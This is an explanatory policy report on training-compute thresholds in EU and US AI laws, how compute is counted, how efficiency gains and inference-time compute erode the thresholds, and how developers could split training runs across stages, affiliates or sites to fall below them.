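# Evading AI compute thresholds through split training runs, distillation and fine-tuning

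## How a training-compute threshold works and which laws use one

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which the law places duties on an AI model's developer. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one, and a bill in the United States Congress would add another. The duties range from filing a form to paying for outside audits. Because they depend on a single number, a developer has a reason to keep that number low, or to make it look low, while still producing a model as capable as those legislators had in mind. The developer might split the training into parts, train a new model on the outputs of a larger one, or build on a model that someone else has already trained and published. Whether any of this works depends largely on which computation the law counts.

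### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, not the speed at which they are performed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the distance a car has travelled. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that a computer stores with a movable decimal point. The American laws count "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot avoid the count by using chips that do arithmetic in whole numbers.

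A language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training runs a large body of text through them in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, the computer first produces a prediction, which costs about two operations per parameter (one multiplication, one addition). It then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which costs about four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

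C = 6ND

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, the formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold of 10^25. The model would reach that threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens. Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 would take ten times that much text, or a model ten times as large trained on the same 16.7 trillion tokens.

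The formula is an approximation. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those N should count only the parameters in use. The formula also doesn't fit reinforcement learning very well, because much of the computation goes into generating attempts at a task before the model learns from them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also describes a second method, which calculates compute from the number of chips, how long they ran and how fast they worked in practice. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. A regulator who has both figures can compare them.

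Neither method specifies which operations to count, and Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard. Published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the first large stage in which a model learns from broad data. They leave out trial runs and everything after pre-training. The laws cover more than these estimates do. The EU's total includes pre-training, the generation of synthetic data (training data produced by a model) and fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. So a model's published figure may well be lower than the one that counts under the law.

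### Why lawmakers chose compute

Erben and colleagues give four reasons for basing a threshold on training compute. Compute correlates roughly with capability. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model yet to test. Outsiders can check it, since a company that rents out chips can see how much computation they did without seeing the model or its data. Compute also correlates with cost, so the rules apply to the companies with the most money and not to university laboratories.

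The link between training compute and capability rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute, data and parameters grow together. Specific abilities improve less smoothly. Pistillo and colleagues note that early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until scores jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests are scored. Either way, training compute can support a rough guess about a model's general level, but it is little help in predicting whether the model can do a particular dangerous thing.

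California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a related complaint in September 2024 when he vetoed Senate Bill 1047, the state's first attempt at a compute threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that his veto message questioned whether regulation should be based on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. The usual reply is that a threshold works as a filter, selecting the models that should be examined, and the examination then deals with the risks. That seems a fair answer for a harmless model above the threshold, because its developer loses little more than some time and money. But it doesn't address the problem of a dangerous model below the threshold, which nobody is obliged to examine.

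Erben and colleagues concede that the link between training compute and capability has weakened. Developers now get part of a model's ability from extra computation when it answers a question, from synthetic data, and from forms of self-play in which a model learns from its own attempts. The researchers still regard compute as the best measure available before deployment, but they would use it only to identify the ten to twenty most advanced models at a given time, not to mark a fixed level of capability over the years.

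### The thresholds and their legal status

The table is current as of early December 2026. It separates duties to register or notify, through which a regulator learns that a developer or model exists, from duties to address the model's risks or disclose more about them.

| Instrument | Line (FLOP) | Status | Registration or notification | Further duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | Notify the Commission | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity |
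| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since 1 January 2026 | None | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report incidents |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | File a disclosure statement | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Signed; takes effect in stages from 1 January 2027 | File a disclosure statement | Much as in New York, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
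| Federal FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Bill, not law | Register with the Commerce Department | Framework, audits, outside verification for the largest developers, emergency orders |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 | Report to the Commerce Department, including safety-test results | None triggered by the line |
| Treaty draft by Scher and colleagues | 10^24 for training, 10^23 for fine-tuning | Proposal | – | Prohibition above the line |

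In the EU, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, if its cumulative compute (training compute summed over every stage that counts) exceeds 10^25. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. The European Commission says providers must notify it once they know they are developing such a model, and its service desk dates the duties from 2 August 2025. Enforcement began a year later. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model for evaluation, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

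The three state laws define a frontier model in almost the same way. In Counsel Stack's copy of the California statute, it is a foundation model (a general model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats this definition and covers anyone who has begun training a model with the intention of passing the threshold, so duties can apply before the model reaches it.

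New York reserves its heavier duties for a "large frontier developer", which, as well as crossing the compute threshold, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. A smaller company that crosses 10^26 must publish a fairly basic report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and refrain from materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing such risk, summarise its risk assessments, and send the state regular summaries of the dangers from models it uses internally. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

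New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statute requires the statement to include names, addresses, owners and contact persons. It does not list training compute, although the new office that administers the law can ask for more. The governor signed the act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

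Illinois followed on 6 July, according to Wilson Sonsini. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed its first chamber requires disclosure statements from January 2027 and safety frameworks and audits from January 2028. Neither California nor New York requires audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. DLA Piper (2026) lists the start dates in all three states side by side.

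A federal law could still override all of the state rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a draft bill with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act. Its pre-emption clause targets the California, New York and Illinois statutes and would stop states from regulating transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two committees on 23 July and no later action. In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a separate Senate draft that would also override state laws. Congress was still considering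 pre-emption on 29 November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), so the state laws stand for now.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), if passed, would keep the 10^26 compute threshold and nearly the same list of what counts toward it. It would change the second test by defining a large developer as one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, which would cover a well-funded company that sells very little. The responsible official could raise the compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it.

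Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. The threshold was 10^26 operations, and it applied until the Secretary of Commerce wrote better technical conditions. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos knew of about twenty models above 10^25 operations but none above 10^26, so the order's general threshold may never have applied to anyone before President Trump revoked it.

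The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues is a different kind of policy because it requires developers to stop training when they reach its threshold, which is a tenth of the European one. Few companies would redesign a training run to avoid filing a form with their contact details, but a ban gives them a stronger reason to do so because they would otherwise have to give up the model.

### What has to be true for a threshold to work

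A rule of this kind rests on four premises, and each can fail separately.

1. *Dangerous capability takes at least the threshold amount of compute.* The premise runs in one direction only. Plenty of models above the line may be harmless without doing the rule much damage, but a dangerous model below it escapes. Better algorithms push this way all the time. So does extra computation at the moment of use, which can make up for some of the training. The EU allows the Commission to amend its figure as technology changes. The FRONTIER Act would permit only increases, although its own criteria include advances in algorithmic efficiency, and those are a reason to lower the line if the aim is to keep catching the same capability.

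2. *The operations behind a capability can be assigned to one model.* This was easy when nearly all the ability came from one long run. It is harder when a large model writes the training data for a small one, or when a company updates a model every few weeks and nobody can say at which point it became a new one. Erben and colleagues suggest counting all computation that contributes directly to changes in the deployed model's parameters, with listed exceptions. Much then depends on the word "directly". An earlier bill in the New York State Senate sidestepped part of the problem by also covering models made through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) from a frontier model, but the amended definition has no such clause.

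3. *They can be assigned to one responsible developer.* The state laws add up the original training and the modifications that "the developer" makes to a preceding model. When one company does everything, the phrase causes no trouble. Suppose instead that one company publishes a model and an unrelated company trains it further. It is then much less clear whether the second company takes on the first one's operations along with the model.

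4. *The regulator can learn the total.* Erben and colleagues divide this into two tasks, checking the amounts that developers declare and making sure that there are no undeclared runs. For the first a regulator can compare the parameter-based and hardware-based figures. For the second they discuss monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers. The starting point is poor: among the companies with models specialised in reasoning, they found that only the Chinese firm DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute.

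### Evasion, avoidance and efficiency drift

A capable model can end up outside the rules in three ways that people often run together.

Evasion means crossing the threshold and hiding it. For example, the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model above trains on 17 trillion tokens but tells the Commission it used 15 trillion. The true total is 1.02 × 10^25 and the declared total is 9 × 10^24, so the developer has broken the law. The rule already applies, so better wording would not help the regulator, which doesn't know the true total.

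Avoidance means arranging the work so that the law's wording does not apply, which is legal unless some rule forbids it. Pistillo and Villalobos found such a gap in Executive Order 14110, which left unclear whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could have openly used 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and another 2 × 10^25 for fine-tuning, and argued that only the pre-training counted. The later state laws count both stages, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

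Efficiency drift is the fall over time in the compute needed for a given capability, and it happens without any intent to evade a threshold. Pistillo and colleagues cite research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that pace, a capability that takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP today would take 5 × 10^24 in eighteen months. A company could then train a model with that capability and fall below the EU AI Act's threshold, which the same capability would have required it to exceed eighteen months earlier.

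Evasion keeps the regulator from knowing how much compute was used in total. Avoidance usually exploits the way the law assigns operations to a model or a developer, and drift weakens the assumption that a model needs a certain amount of compute to be dangerous. Outsiders cannot always tell these cases apart. A developer who stops at 16 trillion tokens has used 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, whether it stopped to stay under the AI Act's threshold or because it ran short of good text. Penalties for concealment apply in neither case, and a clause against deliberate avoidance covers only the first, if someone can prove the motive.

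## Capable models that fall below the threshold without any evasion

A compute threshold works only if dangerous capabilities require at least that much compute to train, and developers can make that assumption false without meaning to. If ordinary engineering produces a leading model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the American state laws don't cover it, and a clause against deliberate avoidance wouldn't either.

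### Claude models trained with less than 10^26 operations

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. The disclosure is important because it includes those frontier models, since Anthropic also sells small models that would probably fall below the threshold anyway.

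The figure appears to include post-training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, links to a clarification by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that the figure covers reinforcement learning. The state laws count that stage too, so Anthropic's total should be close to the legal one. The EU also counts compute used to generate synthetic data, so if the figure leaves that out, the same models have higher totals under the AI Act.

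Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from public clues, replied to backslashN that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, probably took more than 10^26 operations, as did Opus 5.5. He guessed that Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, fell below that threshold. If he is right, the state laws still cover the most capable Claude models on sale but miss models in the tier below. Anthropic's larger models would also keep it classed as a frontier developer, so it would still owe the duties that apply to the company, such as publishing a safety framework. It would avoid only the duties that apply to each frontier model, such as reporting on a new release. A company whose models all stayed under 10^26 would owe neither set of duties.

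Nesov's own earlier estimate shows why outsiders had guessed too high. He had put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each. The formula C = 6ND then gives

6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^26.

After the disclosure he revised this to perhaps 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each:

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7 × 10^25.

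He had inferred the model's size from the cost of running it. He now suspects that Anthropic's chips do less useful work per second than he had assumed, in which case the same running cost pays for a smaller model. He also suspects that Anthropic trained with 16-bit numbers, which chips usually process about half as fast as 8-bit ones, so the cluster would have performed fewer operations in the same time. None of these corrections is very large, but together they cut the estimate by a factor of four and moved the models below the legal threshold. A regulator without the developer's records would be just as unsure.

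Kaplan attributes the low totals to better algorithms, which he says have driven most of the recent growth in capability. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, he thinks a developer that put no limits on its own research might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

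Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, with less than a third spent on serving customers. On chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost roughly $140 million, or under 2% of the half-year bill. Part of the rest pays for experiments through which the company finds ways to make the next run smaller, and a compute count tied to one model mostly leaves those experiments out.

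### How fast the required compute falls

The general pattern behind the Claude figures is efficiency drift. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same tests. Their work gives a rate of algorithmic progress of about sixfold a year. A capability that needs 10^26 operations now would need 10^26 / 6^t after t years. It reaches 10^25 when 6^t = 10:

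t = log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about fifteen months.

Other estimates are lower. The nine-month doubling that Pistillo and colleagues cite is about 2.5-fold a year. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of each year's public methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. They found a 12-fold gain in efficiency from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better models. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

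| Estimate | Gain per year | Time for 10^26 to fall to 10^25 | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 15 months | 5 × 10^23 |
| Cited by Pistillo and colleagues | 2.5 | 30 months | 6 × 10^24 |
| Patel and Han, if the gains multiply | 1.9 | 44 months | 1.5 × 10^25 |

President Biden signed the order that introduced the 10^26 threshold a little over three years ago, so the last column shows roughly how much compute a capability that would have needed 10^26 then should need today. The three estimates differ by a factor of more than thirty. All are well below 10^26, but the slowest rate gives a figure still above the European threshold, and the fastest gives about a twentieth of that threshold. It would be rash to base a legal schedule several years long on the fastest rate, since a small error in a yearly rate compounds.

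Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Ho and colleagues score finished models on benchmarks, so their rate can include improvements in post-training. Patel and Han studied only pre-training and used at most 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the American threshold. Their results may not carry over to large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a technique improves efficiency only 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 operations but fourfold in a run of 10^25. Small experiments would then understate efficiency gains near the legal thresholds. A developer with little compute would also gain less from the technique than a large one.

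A legislator can use a rate of this kind to estimate how soon other developers could match a known level of capability, but it is much less useful for estimating how much compute the first developer needs to reach a new level. The rate is also an average over benchmarks, and the compute needed to design a pathogen or break into a network may fall at a different pace from the compute needed to answer exam questions.

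The loss figures that companies have begun to publish don't show the rate directly either. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. But loss falls when a developer uses more compute as well as when its algorithms improve, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* notes that progress in measured capabilities has not sped up as much.

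How much drift weakens a threshold depends on how capable a model must be to be dangerous. backslashN worries that Kaplan's figures undermine international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Nesov answers that the more dangerous capabilities may still need more compute. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and techniques discovered since then cut the compute needed to a third, a new model at that level would still need about 10^26, and one at the level of Fable 5.2 would need more. On those guesses, the American threshold is about right for today's strongest released models, but at either of the two faster rates in the table, it would become too high within months to cover a new Fable-level model.

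### Extra computation when a model is used

A developer or user can also improve a finished model's results, without adding to its training compute, by letting it work longer on each task. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning, or make many attempts and keep the best.

Generating an answer takes a tiny amount of compute compared with training. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations for a 1,000-token answer and about 2 × 10^16 for a 100,000-token answer. Five hundred million of the longer answers would use 10^25 operations. Long answers are expensive for a company with millions of customers, but someone planning an attack may need only a few.

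This is why Pistillo and Villalobos treat extra compute at the time of use as a possible loophole in training thresholds. Suppose that, on some task, using 100 times more compute per answer improved performance as much as using 10 times more compute in training. A model trained with 10^25 operations could then match one trained with 10^26 on that task, and a user could add the extra compute long after the developer had finished counting the training operations.

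In practice, the exchange rate between training compute and the compute used to answer questions varies a good deal by task, and the best-known examples combine longer reasoning with extra training. Epoch AI, a research group, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI guesses that o1 started from GPT-4o and that its reasoning training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. It estimates that using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have changed the scores very little. Under the state laws, the reasoning training counts towards a threshold, but the compute used to produce longer answers does not.

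Newer data show the same effect across a wider range of tests. Kaplan compared models on Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many benchmarks. 机器之心 reports that GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training loss than o1's successor o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored lower on the index (137 against 149). A rule based only on pre-training would have ranked these two models in the wrong order. Longer working time may not explain the whole gap, since o3 also had more reinforcement learning.

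The trade has limits. Epoch AI points out that reasoning training depends on a strong pre-trained model. A model that lacks specialist knowledge won't necessarily find it by thinking for longer. Making many attempts helps most when it is easy to tell which one succeeded, so it suits software that can be tested better than a new laboratory procedure, which someone has to carry out to learn whether it works.

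*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) anticipated much of this when reasoning models were new. Caputo argued that laws built around pre-training would become less effective as companies turned to other methods, and that the AI Act's focus on "models" fits poorly when the risk comes from systems built around them. Part of his case was that pre-training might be reaching its limits. OpenAI's loss figures for 2026 suggest otherwise, but his conclusion has held up because algorithmic gains in pre-training also lower the compute needed for a given capability.

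### The dispute over lowering the American line to 10^25

An obvious response is to lower the threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, according to 机器之心. In October, a federal bill the company had drafted leaked to the press. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices.

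David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked the draft on 17 October, warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he argued that compliance has fixed costs, which a large laboratory can absorb more easily than a small one (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). The EconoTimes article adds that the proposed threshold is about one-hundredth of the 10^27 operations associated with leading models.

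Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than ten times the proposed amount, and some of those advanced the frontier. These models fall below a threshold of 10^26, though many would probably exceed one of 10^25.

The objection about cost is stronger. At the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million. A well-funded startup can afford that, and more companies will be able to as chips improve. Lowering the threshold also only delays the problem, by between fifteen and forty-four months at the rates in the table.

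Supporters of a lower compute threshold can answer the cost objection by exempting companies below a certain size. If New York kept its $500 million revenue test and moved its compute threshold to 10^25, a startup with $20 million in revenue would owe only the lighter duties, not a safety framework. The large-developer test in the federal FRONTIER Act would also exempt that startup. In an earlier argument with Sacks, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help the whole industry, according to The Decoder. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2026 that the company tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies down, according to Fortune (2026).

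The case for a 10^25 threshold depends heavily on the accompanying size test. With a good test, Sacks's objection is much weaker, although a company exempt because of its size could still train a dangerous model. Anthropic has since said it will revise the draft, but *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a different complaint from Sacks's, made by safety advocates who thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The threshold may therefore stay at 10^25.

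### Whether anyone has sized a run to stay under a line

There is no public evidence that any developer has chosen the size of a training run to stay under a legal threshold. Anthropic is unlikely to have done so, since it volunteered that most of its models are below 10^26 and is lobbying for a threshold that would cover more of them. It also has commercial reasons to keep models small, because smaller models cost less per token to run. Crossing the American threshold also puts fairly little burden on a company.

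Kaplan does expect companies to adapt to a stricter kind of rule. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories pause at agreed levels of pre-training loss until they can monitor their models well enough. According to 机器之心's summary, Kaplan replied that laboratories would move to smaller pre-trained models with much heavier reinforcement learning, and could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost. This is a forecast about a limit nobody has adopted, but it comes from someone who helps run one of these laboratories. It suggests that developers would also respond to a compute limit if it cost them enough.

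If a developer did size its runs this way, outsiders would have trouble noticing. The natural sign would be a cluster of models just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations, like declared incomes that bunch just below a higher tax band. Finding such a cluster requires accurate totals, and Nesov revised the Opus estimate by a factor of four. An error of that size could hide the difference between a model at 9 × 10^25 operations and one at 3 × 10^26.

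## Splitting one training run across stages, companies or sites

A developer whose training run would exceed a compute threshold could try to split it into successive stages, or across companies or sites, so that each part stays below the threshold. Careful wording of the rule can cover most splits into stages. A split between companies can produce a model above the threshold with nobody clearly responsible for it. A split across sites usually leaves everyone's legal duties unchanged but makes the total compute harder for a regulator to discover.

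There is no clear technical boundary between one training run and the next. Large runs stop when chips fail, and engineers restart them from the last saved copy of the model's weights (its parameters). Whether the pause lasts a minute or a month makes almost no technical difference, because the weights hold what the model has learnt so far. Erben and colleagues add that developers could be moving towards continuous training, in which compute builds up over a long period without a clear start or end. A legal test based on when training starts and stops would therefore be fairly arbitrary. A more sensible test is whether each stage began from the weights that an earlier stage produced.

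### Stages that continue from the same weights

Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, saves the weights, and continues from them in a second stage of the same size. After fifteen stages the total is

15 × (8 × 10^24) = 1.2 × 10^26.

No stage reaches the European threshold of 10^25, let alone the American one of 10^26, but the finished model has passed both.

The AI Act deals with this case through the word "cumulative". Under the European Commission's interpretation in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and any later development by the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) "forms part of the same model's lifecycle". The fifteen stages therefore count as one model, which passes 10^25 during the second stage. The guidelines do not bind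 the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) reaches the same result with a different rule, which counts the original training run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier model. After twelve stages the total is 9.6 × 10^25. The thirteenth raises it to 1.04 × 10^26, which makes the model a frontier model.

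The duties can start before the total passes the threshold if the developer planned the whole series. Like New York's act, SB 53 covers a person who has begun training a model and "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. The Commission expects providers to estimate the cumulative total before the large pre-training run starts, and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate is over the threshold. A company with a budget for fifteen stages would have to give that notice at the start of the first. A company that really decides one stage at a time has to keep a running total and notify the Commission once it knows the model will pass 10^25. Internal budgets and chip reservations would be useful evidence of whether a company had planned the later stages from the start.

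A recital in the AI Act (part of the explanatory text before its articles) leaves some room for argument because it describes cumulative compute as covering work done to improve a model "prior to deployment". The company in the example could release its model after the first stage and claim that the other fourteen don't count. The Commission rejects this claim in its guidelines, where it treats development after release as part of the same lifecycle and tells providers to monitor their compute throughout. The company would also deploy each improved version, so the earlier stages would all come before some deployment. Counting all the stages seems the better reading, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

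California's SB 53 does not define "material", which makes the term hard to apply. A stage of 8 × 10^24 operations is surely material, but a weekly update of 10^22 operations might not be. A hundred such updates would add 10^24 operations, only 1% of the American threshold, so the gap matters little unless developers start to do much more of their training in small updates.

A company might also train several models side by side and then join their weights into one. Erben and colleagues considered ten models of 10^25 operations each, combined into a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. They recommended counting only the largest component, which gives 10^25, because joining models adds less capability than the sum of their compute suggests. They conceded that a developer could hide operations this way and said regulators might have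 to switch to adding them up. The Commission's guidelines already add up the compute behind all weights that a provider merges or builds on, which gives 10^26 for the ten models. This will overstate the capability of some merged models, but a provider can present evidence that its model is weaker than the total implies. If only the largest component counted, the regulator would have to notice that developers were hiding operations before it could correct the count.

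### Companies that share the training

All these clauses work well when one company carries out every stage, but less well when the stages are split between companies. The EU and California treat that case quite differently.

| Who does the training | EU, under the Commission's guidelines | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| One company, in fifteen stages | Counts every stage | Counts every stage that is a "material" modification |
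| A contractor, for company B | B answers for the total | Probably B, since it pays for the computing power |
| Company A, which sells a base model to unrelated company B | B answers for the total if it adds more than a third of A's compute | Unclear if neither has used more than 10^26 itself |
| Two companies with the same owner, one after the other | Counts the total if one acts on the other's behalf | No clause adds affiliates' compute together |
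| A joint venture | Usually the venture's coordinator, sometimes the venture itself | The venture, if it is a legal person and does the training |

If company A trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations and sells it to company B, which adds 5 × 10^25, the total is 1.2 × 10^26. SB 53 appears to make the result a frontier model, because the definition adds later modifications to the original run. But the duties fall on a "frontier developer", which the act defines by the computing power "the person has used, or intends to use". Neither company has used more than 7 × 10^25 itself, so the result could be a frontier model without a frontier developer, and neither company would have to publish a report on it.

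California could reasonably reply that the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the definition of a frontier model, so the compute from the original run counts as B's once B has the weights. But the words "the person has used" fit B's position better, and a company facing penalties would rely on them.

The EU's rules easily cover this sale, since A's base model is already above 10^25 operations. The case is harder if A uses 9 × 10^24 operations and B adds 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indication of such a change is that the modification took more than a third of the original model's compute. B added only 22%, so it is probably not a provider, and A's own model is below the threshold.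 If B had added 4 × 10^24 instead, or 44%, it would be a provider. It would then have to count A's compute too, because it built on A's weights, for a total of 1.3 × 10^25.

If fifteen unrelated companies each carried out one of the fifteen stages and sold the weights to the next, the third company would be the last to owe duties as a provider under the one-third test, for a model with a fifth of the final model's compute. The second company would double the compute and the third would add half as much again, so both would become providers of models above 10^25. The fourth would add 8 × 10^24 to a model that had already taken 2.4 × 10^25, which is exactly a third, but the test requires more than a third. Each company after that would add a smaller share.

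This assumes that "the original model" means the version each company bought. If it means the first model in the chain, every company in the example passes the test. The one-third figure is also only indicative, so the Commission can depart from it and look at whether the model has changed significantly. Fifteen unrelated companies are unlikely to build a frontier model this way. But a relative threshold becomes easier to stay under as the model grows, and this would also apply to companies that further train weights anyone can download.

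Affiliates are a more realistic problem, because a large company can set up a subsidiary in a few days and keep full control of it. SB 53 defines an affiliate broadly, as any person that controls, is controlled by or shares a controller with another, but it uses the definition only for the $500 million revenue test, which is the same as New York's. The compute test comes first and refers to one person. If one subsidiary uses 7 × 10^25 operations and its sister company adds 5 × 10^25, each can argue that it isn't a frontier developer, and then the group's revenue doesn't matter.

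This may well be an oversight, since the drafters had the right term available. A court could also decide that the parent company directed the whole project and so "used" all the computing power. The Commission's wording is safer. It includes training done on the provider's behalf, and applies the more lenient rule for modifiers only to companies that are distinct from the original provider and do not act for it. In doubtful cases, it takes into account who controls the model weights. Two subsidiaries that follow one parent's training plan would have trouble qualifying for the more lenient rule.

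The AI Act's threshold applies to the model, so all the compute used by partners in a joint venture counts, and the only open question is who has to do the paperwork. Under SB 53, whether the compute is counted together depends on how the partners organise themselves. If the venture is a separate legal entity and runs the training, it has used all the compute. If three companies each train the model for a while on their own chips under a contract, they can make the same argument as the two subsidiaries.

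### Sites joined by slow networks

Under either law, a company that trains one model in five data centres adds up all the operations, just as it would if it used a single data centre. Splitting a run geographically is therefore useful mainly to a developer that wants to hide the total. Until recently it was hardly possible, because training needs a very fast network.

In ordinary large-scale training, many chips hold copies of the same model and work on different pieces of text. After each batch, every copy produces a gradient, which is a list of how much each parameter should change. The copies have to average their gradients before starting the next batch, or they would become different models. Each gradient is about as large as the model itself, so a model with 100 billion parameters produces a gradient of 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

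A data-centre link of 400 gigabits per second carries 200 gigabytes in four seconds, and data centres use many such links at once. An ordinary business connection of one gigabit per second needs about 27 minutes. If each batch contains 16 million tokens, a run of 15 trillion tokens has about 940,000 batches, and exchanging this data once per batch over the slower connection would take more than 47 years. The largest models don't fit on a single chip, so engineers also divide their layers among chips, which then also have to exchange data in the middle of each batch.

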